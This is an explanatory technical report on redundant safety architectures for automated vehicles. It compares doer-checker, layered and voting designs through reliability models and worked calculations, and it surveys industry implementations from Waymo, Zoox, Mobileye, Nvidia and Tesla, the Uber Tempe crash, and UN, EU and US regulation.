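The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed the channel-wise design. As TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes it, the nominal channel, the monitor and the fallback are each treated as a unit that fails as a whole, so if one chip in the nominal computer breaks, the entire computer is considered faulty. The monitor checks the paths from both the nominal channel and the fallback, and two simple selectors act on the results. The selectors also send the commands they received back to the monitor, so it can detect when a channel has sent it one path and the selectors a different one.

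In *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent held by Carnegie Mellon University, Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) give each driving channel its own checker, called a safety gate. The nominal channel and its gate form the primary layer, and the fallback and its gate form the "safing" layer. If the primary layer fails, the safing layer stops the car.

The table shows how the three designs with a monitor respond to a single failure in the models.

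| What fails | Channel-wise | Layered | AD-EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal channel | Fallback stops the car | Fallback stops the car | Fallback stops the car |
| Monitor of the nominal channel goes silent | Stored manoeuvre | Fallback stops the car | Stored manoeuvre |
| Fallback goes silent | Nominal channel stops the car | Car drives on | Nominal channel stops the car |
| Fallback plans dangerous paths | Monitor notices, nominal channel stops the car | Gate notices, car drives on | Nobody notices until a takeover |

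The layered design can lose any one of its complex parts without needing the stored manoeuvre. However, it lets the car keep driving without a fallback, which breaks Törngren and colleagues' rule that the car must stop when its supervisor fails.

### Working, safe and unsafe

Drago and colleagues built each model as a stochastic activity network, a diagram in which random events move parts from working to failed. Every modelled car starts in the working state and never returns to it after leaving. It ends in either a safe state, which is a controlled stop, or an unsafe one.

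The models treat driving channels and monitors as complex components, which can fail by going silent or becoming erratic. An erratic driving channel sends dangerous commands, while an erratic monitor may reject a good path or accept a dangerous one. The models treat voters and selectors as simple components, which can fail only by going silent.

If a healthy channel performs the final manoeuvre, the car always ends in the safe state. It ends in the unsafe state if it follows a dangerous path or if the stored manoeuvre fails. In the channel-wise design, for example, a healthy monitor prevents an erratic nominal channel from causing harm, but if the monitor has begun to accept everything, the selectors pass on the dangerous path.

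| Input | Baseline | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a complex part | 10⁻⁵ per hour | – |
| Failure rate of a simple part | 10⁻⁶ per hour | – |
| Share of complex failures that are independent | 0.875 | 0.80 and 0.95 |
| Share of complex failures that are erratic | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Success of the stored manoeuvre | 0.85 | 0.75 and 0.95 |
| Disagreement among healthy channels (voting only) | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per hour | – |

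The remaining 12.5% of complex failures are common-cause failures. The paper's list of inputs gives 0.80 as the lowest independent share, but its discussion gives 0.85.

Two formulas define the main measures at time *t*:

S(t) = 1 − P_unsafe(t)

R(t) = 1 − P_unsafe(t) − P_safe(t)

Safety, *S*, is the probability that the car has not ended in the unsafe state. Reliability, *R*, is the probability that it is still running, which is also its availability if there are no repairs. A safe stop therefore lowers reliability but not safety. Drago and colleagues calculated both for 5,000 to 35,000 operating hours. At an average of 80 km/h, that is 400,000 to 2.8 million kilometres, so even the shortest period would cover the working life of many private cars.

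### Which design does best?

The table ranks the designs under the baseline values, with 1 being best. Designs share a range of ranks where their order changes over time or the difference between them is unclear. The ranking for continued running is the same whether it is based on reliability or average running time.

| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Continued running | Safe stop in the end |
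|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 1 | 3 | 4–6 |
| Channel-wise | 2–3 | 5 | 2 |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting, rare disagreement | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–6 |
| Voting, medium disagreement | 5 | 1–2 | 4–6 |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 | 3 |

When the channels seldom disagree, voting keeps the car running longest because the car can continue after losing a channel. In this case, voting also starts out safer than the channel-wise design, but it later becomes the less safe of the two because the car keeps driving with less protection as channels fail.

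When channels disagree often, voting is the worst design for both safety and running time, even if all of them are healthy. As a rough calculation, if every disagreement triggers the stored manoeuvre, which fails 15% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, then 15% of disagreements end in a failed manoeuvre.

| Disagreements per hour | Cars stopped by 35,000 hours | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
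| 10⁻⁶ | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 4% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 15% |

In the last row, nearly every car has stopped, so the unsafe share can hardly rise further. Drago and colleagues report that their safety curve also levels off.

Even the highest rate is only one irreconcilable disagreement in 10,000 hours, which seems optimistic for three separately written planners. Engineers can widen the voters' tolerances to avoid stops caused by these disagreements, but two wrong paths are then more likely to count as a majority.

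### Why the order changes in the long run

The layered design is the safest over the modelled times, but it is among the most likely to end unsafely if every car runs until it stops permanently. A simplified example with two invented designs shows how both can be true.

The cautious design stops at its first failure. Failures occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 5% of the stops go wrong. The persistent design has a main layer and a backup layer, each of which fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the main layer fails first, the backup stops the car safely. If the backup fails first, the car drives on. When the main layer then fails too, only the stored manoeuvre is left, and it goes wrong 15% of the time. The probabilities of an unsafe end by time *t* are

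cautious: 0.05 · (1 − e^(−0.00003t))

persistent: 0.075 · (1 − e^(−0.00002t))²

| Operating time | Cautious design | Persistent design |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 15,000 hours | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 35,000 hours | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| No limit | 5% | 7.5% |

In the first few thousand hours, the persistent design is about ten times safer because it ends unsafely only if two failures happen in a particular order. After more than 70,000 hours, it becomes the less safe design because many of the cars still running have lost their backup.

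If the persistent design also stopped whenever it lost its backup, a healthy layer would perform every stop and none of these failures would end unsafely, but the average running time would fall from 50,000 to 25,000 hours. The ranking therefore depends partly on the rule for when to stop, which engineers could change without rearranging the channels.

The example leaves out erratic and common-cause failures and does not reproduce every result of the full models. In the example, the persistent design depends more on the stored manoeuvre than the cautious one does. In the models of Drago and colleagues, the success of that manoeuvre affects AD-EYE and the channel-wise design much more than it affects the layered design.

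AD-EYE's results are harder to explain. Up to 35,000 hours it is less safe than the channel-wise design, although fewer of its cars have stopped, but eventually it stops safely slightly more often. Both results can hold only if its unsafe outcomes come unusually early, whereas hidden failures should build up late. Drago and colleagues suggest that the channel-wise design performs more emergency manoeuvres, which expose it to more unsafe outcomes. The eventual difference in safe stops is slight, so it is a weak reason to prefer AD-EYE.

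### Why more erratic failures can mean a longer run

Drago and colleagues found that, for the channel-wise design and AD-EYE, a car's average running time increases as the share of erratic failures rises, although one would expect it to decrease.

A monitor that goes silent triggers the stored manoeuvre, which ends the journey at once. An erratic failure may instead lead to a controlled manoeuvre, which takes longer. In AD-EYE, an erratic fallback can also go unnoticed, in which case the car keeps driving.

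The extra length of the manoeuvre probably explains little of the increase. A few minutes hardly matter in a running time of tens of thousands of hours, unless the models assume a very long manoeuvre. Hidden failures are a more likely cause. For example, a monitor that wrongly accepts everything has no effect while the nominal channel is healthy. A longer running time is then a bad sign, because the car keeps driving with an undetected fault.

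As the share of erratic failures rises, the layered design's running time barely changes, but its eventual outcome becomes clearly less safe. With voting, erratic failures shorten the running time. After one channel has gone silent, the last channel can drive on if a second goes silent too, but if the second becomes erratic, the two remaining outputs disagree and the voters stop the car.

### Assumptions that could change the order

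All complex parts have the same failure rate in these models, although engineers add a separate monitor largely because it can be simpler than the nominal channel. Drago and colleagues chose equal rates because no reliable data supported different ones. They report that the ranking stays the same when all the rates change together, but this does not test whether it would change if only the monitor's rate fell.

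In the channel-wise design, the monitor goes silent on its own at a rate of 0.875 × 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a 15% failure rate for the stored manoeuvre, this gives 9 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe ends per hour, about 90 times TTTech Auto's limit of 10⁻⁸ system failures per hour for a level 4 system. If the monitor failed a tenth as often, unsafe ends from this cause would also fall to a tenth. AD-EYE would benefit in the same way, but the layered design would gain less because its fallback already covers a silent gate. A better monitor could therefore change how the designs rank.

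An earlier comparison, *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), did allow for different failure rates. It assigned a lower rate to a fallback that runs with a reduced load until the primary path fails. The design with this fallback was more reliable than triple redundancy. A design with a normal and a safety path was about as reliable as triple redundancy, since both fail when two paths fail. Better error detection helped this design little because the extra checks also put more load on the hardware.

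The way the models split failures into independent and common-cause ones leads to another odd result. The average running time falls as the independent share rises. With three complex parts, a failure rate *λ* for each and an independent share *p*, the first failure occurs at roughly

3λp + λ(1 − p) = λ(1 + 2p)

if all the common causes together count as one event. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 shortens the average time to the first failure from about 38,500 to 34,500 hours. Each part's total failure rate stays fixed, so one shared failure turns into several separate ones. Engineers who separate two power supplies remove a shared failure without adding others, so the result is no argument against independence.

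How much a checker adds also depends on where it runs. *SafeDSE* (2026) lists the faults that different doer-checker pairs cover. A checker on its own processor can still detect a bad output after a random hardware fault in the doer's processor. The checker also needs a different implementation to cover a design fault in the doer. Drago and colleagues represent all of this with a single number, the independent share.

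#### No repairs and no delays

The models leave failed parts unrepaired for up to 35,000 hours, whereas a fleet operator would service its cars. Suppose a workshop replaces every failed part after each 1,000 hours of driving. The cautious design from the simplified example would still have 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe ends per hour, because a single failure is enough to cause one. The persistent design would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, because both layers would have to fail between two services. Common-cause failures would narrow this gap, but regular servicing favours a design like the layered one, provided that the car reports when its fallback has failed.

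Drago and colleagues also leave out the delay between a fault and its detection. Including it would probably affect some designs more than others. Voters never pass on an outvoted command, and in TTTech Auto's description of the channel-wise design, the monitor approves each command before the selectors forward it. AD-EYE's monitor checks whether the nominal channel stays within its envelope, so it may react only after the car has begun to misbehave.

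#### Selectors that can only go silent

The models leave out erratic failures of voters and selectors. TTTech Auto says that lockstep processors and similar techniques can limit how the selectors fail. This omission matters because a selector that forwards a command the monitor has rejected makes the monitor's check ineffective. If 1% of selector failures had this effect, two selectors with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour each would produce 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is twice TTTech Auto's limit for the whole system.

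#### Safe stops and missed pedestrians

Whether a controlled stop is safe depends on what the fallback can still sense, although a stop by a healthy fallback is always counted as safe, wherever the car comes to rest. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out that a car may keep enough sensing overall but too little in one direction, for example when its fallback has no rear sensing. In reviewing earlier studies, they note that Drago and colleagues do not address the operating domain or the direction of sensing. They also argue that the hardware a car needs after a fault depends on whether it must continue the journey or only stop. Their method takes this into account, but so far they have applied it only to an invented vehicle.

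The models' largest omission is functional insufficiencies, which far outnumbered faults in the Californian test reports. An erratic channel in the models resembles one that misses a pedestrian, but its failure is random and permanent. Glare may blind a healthy channel for only two seconds, and it may blind the monitor at the same time. Fu and colleagues note that the doer-checker arrangement depends on an ideal monitor. An arbiter cannot help if every world model misses the pedestrian, as in the simulations in *The Safety Shell*. The ranking by Drago and colleagues is therefore useful for choosing a response to computer faults, but of little use for judging which design misses the fewest pedestrians.

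### What follows for the Safety Executive and 1oo2D?

Drago and colleagues did not model the Safety Executive pattern or 1oo2D. Some of their inputs still show where these designs would be vulnerable.

Like AD-EYE, Douglass's Safety Executive has a fallback that nothing checks, but its watchdog mainly detects missing or mistimed signals. With the baseline inputs, the nominal channel becomes erratic 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If the watchdog missed all of these failures, their rate alone would be 300 times TTTech Auto's limit. The later Safety Channel pattern is closer to the channel-wise design because its health monitor checks both driving channels.

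Neither version necessarily ranks the same as the design it most resembles. In the models, the car stops immediately when the monitor fails, but in Douglass's pattern a failed executive may go unnoticed, which would increase both the average running time and the danger. The models also leave out the benefit of choosing a manoeuvre to suit the road, which is the main reason to have an executive.

A 1oo2D pair has no separate monitor, so its self-checks must turn erratic failures into silent ones. If they detect 99% of dangerous failures, roughly 1% remain erratic, far below the 10% to 50% that Drago and colleagues tried. Elektrobit calls diagnostic coverage the crucial factor in comparing 1oo2D with a two-out-of-three vote, for both software and hardware faults. This suggests that 1oo2D handles silent failures well and that its safety depends on its coverage, but the models do not show how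 much coverage it would need to outperform voting or the layered design.

The total of 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour in the 1oo2D worked example is not comparable with the 9 × 10⁻⁷ from a silent monitor in the channel-wise design. The 1oo2D example assumed that the common-cause share is 2% instead of 12.5% and that the remaining channel always stops the car safely.

### The working group behind the comparison

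The four designs come from a 2023 report by the Safety & Architecture working group of The Autonomous, an industry network. Driving Vision News' *Europeans Pull Together in AV Safety Push* (2021) lists Audi, the chipmakers NXP and Arm, Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, the Fraunhofer Institute, the software firm Five AI and KTH as participants.

The group described designs from research and industry at a comparable level of detail and judged them by qualitative criteria. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), these covered availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the handling of functional insufficiencies. The group sorted the designs into monolithic (a single channel), symmetric (equal channels) and asymmetric (channels with different jobs). It found that the most suitable designs combined a doer, a checker and a fallback,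 partly because this makes it easier to split a high integrity level between channels. It considered making the parts sufficiently independent a key challenge.

The models only partly support this judgement. The layered and channel-wise designs are the safest over 35,000 hours, but the voting design runs longer if its channels seldom disagree. The models cannot test the group's other reasons, such as simplicity, cybersecurity and easier splitting of integrity levels.

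The model results are also not independent confirmation. Drago and colleagues took their designs from the group's report and based their inputs on preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with the group. Moritz Antlanger and Sascha Drenkelforth, two of the 2026 paper's five authors, work for the automotive software company TTTech Auto, and the paper credits them with conceptualization. Antlanger also co-wrote the group's report, as did Martin Törngren of KTH, who developed AD-EYE with Naveen Mohan.

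TTTech Auto started The Autonomous in 2019 and has a commercial interest in the outcome of this comparison. Its *Fail-operational architecture for highly automated driving unveiled* presents components for a doer and a fallback, developed with the chipmaker Infineon. The company also holds a patent, whose inventors include Poledna, Niedrist and Kopetz, on a simple decision unit that selects between the results of several complex programs. In the company's *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*, its research director Wilfried Steiner argues for designs with a monitor but notes that studies of the trade-offs are largely missing.

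Kopetz's channel-wise arrangement, the company's preferred design, is less safe than the layered design from Carnegie Mellon over the modelled times, and it runs for less time than any design except voting with frequent disagreement. Drago and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers can change the inputs. The comparison still lacks failure data from real vehicles, and its authors call the numerical differences indicative.

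## Do vehicles on the road have separate safety channels, and do the rules require them?

Some vehicles have a separate safety channel. Waymo, Zoox, Mobileye and Nvidia each describe one, though each company separates a different part of the system. Tesla argues that cross-checking with other sensors makes a car less safe. The UN, EU and German rules require outcomes, such as reaching a minimal risk condition after a failure, and largely let the manufacturer choose the architecture. The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving.

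Nearly everything known about the vehicles comes from the companies. They explain what their backups are for, but publish little about how often the backups act, or act when they shouldn't.

### Waymo's second computer

Waymo's robotaxis carry a secondary computer that runs constantly in the background. According to Waymo, it is designed to detect when the primary system has failed and then stop the car safely. The cars also have backup steering, braking and power, and sensors with overlapping fields of view. Because the secondary computer detects the failure and handles the stop, it resembles the supervisor of Törngren and colleagues. It is suited to the first test failure, in which the nominal computer stops producing output.

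A primary system can miss a pedestrian even when it has no fault. For this case, Waymo (2020) describes independent collision avoidance systems that scan the road close to the car and slow or stop it if the primary system does not detect or respond to an object in its path. They work like a monitor with its own perception. That description is six years old, and Waymo has not published how far these systems share sensors with the primary one, or how often they have braked.

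### Zoox's collision checker

In August 2026, Amazon's Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas for rides in a robotaxi without human controls. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company published its safety case framework at the same time to build public trust. The Next Web (2026) reports that the design includes a separate collision checker, which runs its own perception and can reject a path the main system has planned.

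A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes the collision avoidance system as running in parallel with the main driving software and working from raw sensor data. It uses interpretable geometric algorithms and deep learning to detect imminent collisions along the intended path, and must do so with little computing power. Its perception and judgement are therefore separate from those of the main software, but it apparently reads the same sensors, so spray on them could impair both systems.

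The checker has a much smaller task than the main software, which is the usual argument for a simple safety channel. However, it uses deep learning, whereas Törngren and colleagues prefer algorithms built on physical models. A learned detector may recognise more pedestrians than a geometric one, but engineers cannot predict which pedestrians it will miss.

A wrong prediction can lead to a crash, as a Zoox filing to the US road safety regulator shows. In San Francisco on 28 April 2024, a motorcycle riding between the lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and moved sideways across its lane. The driving software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car. Zoox attributes the braking to its automated driving software in general, so the crash is not evidence against the collision checker in particular.

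Zoox judges the whole vehicle against a human benchmark. It builds the benchmark from US crash and mileage data and adjusts it for the mix of road speeds where the robotaxi drives, according to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own text reposted by CleanTechnica. Zoox concedes that a measure based on likelihood cannot capture rare avoidance situations, so it also keeps a set of tests in which the robotaxi must at least match a competent human. Zoox does not publish the figure its fleet currently reaches, according to The Next Web. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much the collision checker contributes.

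### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye announced two separate self-driving systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and laser scanners. Each builds its own model of the world, so low sun that blinds the cameras need not affect the second system.

Mobileye then has to combine their outputs. If any one of the cameras, the radar or the laser scanner can trigger braking, needless braking becomes three times as frequent, according to notes on a talk by the company's chief executive in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. A majority vote avoids this for yes-or-no questions, but Mobileye points out that there is no majority when the three systems produce three different outputs, such as turning left, turning right and going straight on.

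Its solution has three parts: a primary, a guardian and a fallback. The primary proposes an answer, such as a path or the position of the lane, and the guardian judges only whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's answer. According to a theorem in Mobileye's slides, if each part fails with a probability of at most *ε* and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability on the order of *ε*².

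The result is easy to check by listing the ways in which the car can end up with a wrong answer:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with a probability of ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too, with a probability of (1 − ε)·ε².
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong, again with a probability of (1 − ε)·ε².

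The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. If each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million.

That figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose that 1% of the primary's errors have a cause, such as a wet road, that also makes the guardian err. These shared errors would occur ten times in a million cases, more than three times as often as all the others together. Using different sensors makes shared errors less likely, but Mobileye has not published a measured rate for them.

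The arrangement closely resembles AD-EYE, and in both, nothing checks the fallback. The scheme can also operate inside a single perception system, for instance to locate the lane. The three results it compares then don't necessarily come from three separate computers.

Mobileye treats errors of perception separately from errors of driving policy, its term for deciding what to do next. It uses redundant sensing to address perception errors and the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to address policy errors. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) describe the mean time between failures as easy to understand and measure, but they do not consider it a sufficient test of safety.

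### Nvidia's two stacks and the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The chipmaker Nvidia pairs an end-to-end stack with a safety-certified conventional stack for perception and planning. The end-to-end stack runs Alpamayo, a neural network that takes in video, reasons about the scene and produces a path. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator". Huang said in January 2026 that the evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident in the situation and otherwise returns to the conventional stack.

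This is close to Sha's Simplex architecture, with the evaluator as the decision logic. If Alpamayo misses a pedestrian and classifies the road as clear with high confidence, the evaluator has to detect the error from some other source, and Nvidia has not publicly explained how it would.

NVIDIA named the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car with this software, starting with what it calls "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level. The driver must supervise the car throughout and is the final fallback, so the CLA does not need a channel that can pull onto the shoulder without help. The car provides experience with switching between the two stacks, but little evidence about a takeover with no driver to fall back on.

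For higher levels of automation, NVIDIA's safety report describes diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software, which carmakers can add in modules. How independent the two stacks are therefore depends on the car. If both ran on a single computer, they would protect against some software errors but not a loss of power.

### The case for one learned system

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its driving system uses cameras and an end-to-end neural network. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in an August 2025 post on X that radar and laser scanners reduce safety because, when they disagree with the cameras, the car has to choose which reading to act on. Musk had earlier dismissed laser scanners as expensive and unnecessary.

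Musk's question about how to choose when two channels disagree is a serious one, because Sha's model, which favours a simple partner, assumes a perfect test for choosing between the two programs. Because real danger is so rare, most of a second channel's braking may be unnecessary even if its false-alarm rate is low.

Cost also affects safety. A second set of sensors makes each car more expensive, so fewer people buy one, and a company whose network learns from its customers' driving gets less data. Engineers also have to maintain the second stack and retest it whenever the car changes, and they might prevent more crashes by spending that effort on the main network.

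However, the objection is weaker against a car that has a good rule for handling disagreements, such as fused free space, the Safety Shell or Mobileye's guardian. The first two avoided needless stops in simulation. Musk also said in the same post that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors disagreed, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November.

Cameras alone do not prevent needless braking either. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after 354 complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints came after Tesla had begun to remove the radar, though they do not establish a cause.

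In 2019 Tesla presented a driving computer with two chips, each with its own power supply. This resembles an identical 1oo2 pair, which helps if one chip breaks but not if the system misses a pedestrian. Tesla has not disclosed how much of the driving software either chip in its current cars could run alone.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Fear of needless braking contributed to the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

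| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at about 70 km/h. |
| 5.2 s to 1.5 s | The classification changes several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that she is in the car's path and that a collision is imminent. It suppresses hard braking. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down gently. |
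| 0 s | The car hits her at about 63 km/h. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. As a result, it never detected that she was walking across the road, and most of the time it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along a lane.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because its software often reported dangers that did not exist. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed only to give an alert and brake gently. By a rough calculation, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the danger. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the most Uber's software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h and given her more time to get clear.

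The Volvo also had its own emergency braking with pedestrian detection, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. Uber did this because its radar could have interfered with Volvo's, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems at once. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the situation with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

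The simulations suggest that a second channel with its own rules would probably have saved the pedestrian. Uber's own sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, so the second channel would not have needed a better view of the road. But a nominal channel that kept the object's history and braked for anything solid in the car's path might also have avoided the crash, so the case does not show that a separate channel was necessary. Volvo's system was a driver assistance function, which could brake for a pedestrian but could not have brought a driverless car to the shoulder after a computer failure.

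The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road while looking at a phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber then removed the suppression and changed its installation so that Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The two systems could evidently work together, but someone had to decide which had priority in controlling the brakes.

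### What the rules demand

UN Regulation 157 has applied since January 2021 to level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, at first up to 60 km/h and since January 2023 up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation gives several options for handling faults, including running on part of the system or switching to a separate one. Under the regulation, a single perception error should also not lead to a hazardous event, even when no component has failed. This comes close to requiring a second way of perceiving the road, but a manufacturer may show compliance by other means.

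On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a broader framework, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted it both as a global technical regulation, for countries that will write it into their own law, including the United States, and as UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries in the second group have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

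The global rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and they define functions and methods of proof instead of specific technologies, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a security company. They call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for official guidance, explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this state, but not how to reach it or where to stop. A car that stops in its lane and one that drives to the nearest parking space could both comply.

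The main evidence is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts rely more on this case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests. A company can present a second channel as part of its argument, but without one it has to explain what else stops the car when the main computer fails.

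The next table separates the required outcome from anything the rules and standards contain about architecture.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Required outcome | Closest it comes to a second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond | A separate system is one option for handling faults |
| UN global technical regulation | Adopted; countries have to write it into national law | Mitigated risk condition when necessary | Leaves the method open |
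| UN Regulation 185 | Objections possible until the end of January 2027 | As above | As above |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with later amendments | Minimal risk manoeuvre to the safest possible place | The safety concept must consider a backup |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force; rules for driverless cars since 2021 | Minimal risk condition at the system's limits | Requires an accident-avoidance system, but not a separate one |
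| US federal law | No performance standard for automated driving | None specific to automated driving | None |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | No unreasonable risk from malfunctions | Allows decomposition between independent parts |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary specification, published in 2025 | Evidence that the automated system is safe | Guidance on design and testing |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary US standard | A complete safety case | Asks for arguments about redundancy, without fixing a design |

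ISO/TS 5083 originated in a 2019 white paper by eleven companies, including BMW, Audi, Baidu and Intel. The paper derives architectures from safety principles, but according to its introduction, it is not meant as a minimum or maximum standard.

#### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. Its original text requires the system to diagnose its own faults and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving. The vehicle should brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure, and should stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It may drive on only after an operator or self-checks have confirmed that the cause is gone.

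A single computer that does everything cannot achieve these outcomes, because it cannot perform a manoeuvre once it has failed. Some other part of the vehicle has to keep working, but that part could be quite simple, perhaps a brake controller with a stored path, since the regulation allows for a worse stop after a severe failure. The safety concept must include the possibility of falling back to partial operation "or even to a back-up system". Under this wording, the maker must consider a backup but need not install a second driving channel.

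The regulation also does not specify whether a car may keep driving after losing its safety channel. It requires a safe response to any fault that does not significantly compromise performance. A manufacturer could argue that the nominal channel still drives as well as before, as in the Detour mode of the Distributed Safety Mechanism. Törngren and colleagues would require the car to stop after losing its safety channel.

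The text is stricter about missed objects than one might expect from its rules on faults. The system must handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, and the text gives low sun glaring into the cameras as an example. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The text also suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This limit covers deaths from every cause, so a company cannot meet it just by protecting the car against computer faults.

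Some outcomes also restrict the architecture indirectly, through time. If a vehicle cuts in at 60 km/h less than the automated car's speed, the car must avoid a crash whenever more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. The figure allows 0.1 seconds to start braking, 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, and a deceleration of 6 m/s²:

16.7/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 ≈ 1.64 s

If the nominal channel misses the other vehicle and the safety channel needs 0.3 seconds to detect this and take over, the safety channel would then have to brake at about 7 m/s² to avoid the crash. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so a safety channel that was already tracking it could act in time.

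#### The United States and China

Axios notes that developers in the United States largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. The federal regulator, NHTSA, helped draft the global rules and asked for public comments on them in January 2026. According to its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of the regulation, and a country that cannot do so must tell the UN forum why. The June vote therefore did not require American companies to reach a minimal risk condition, let alone install a second channel.

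China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs. These could cover architecture, but the minutes do not list them.
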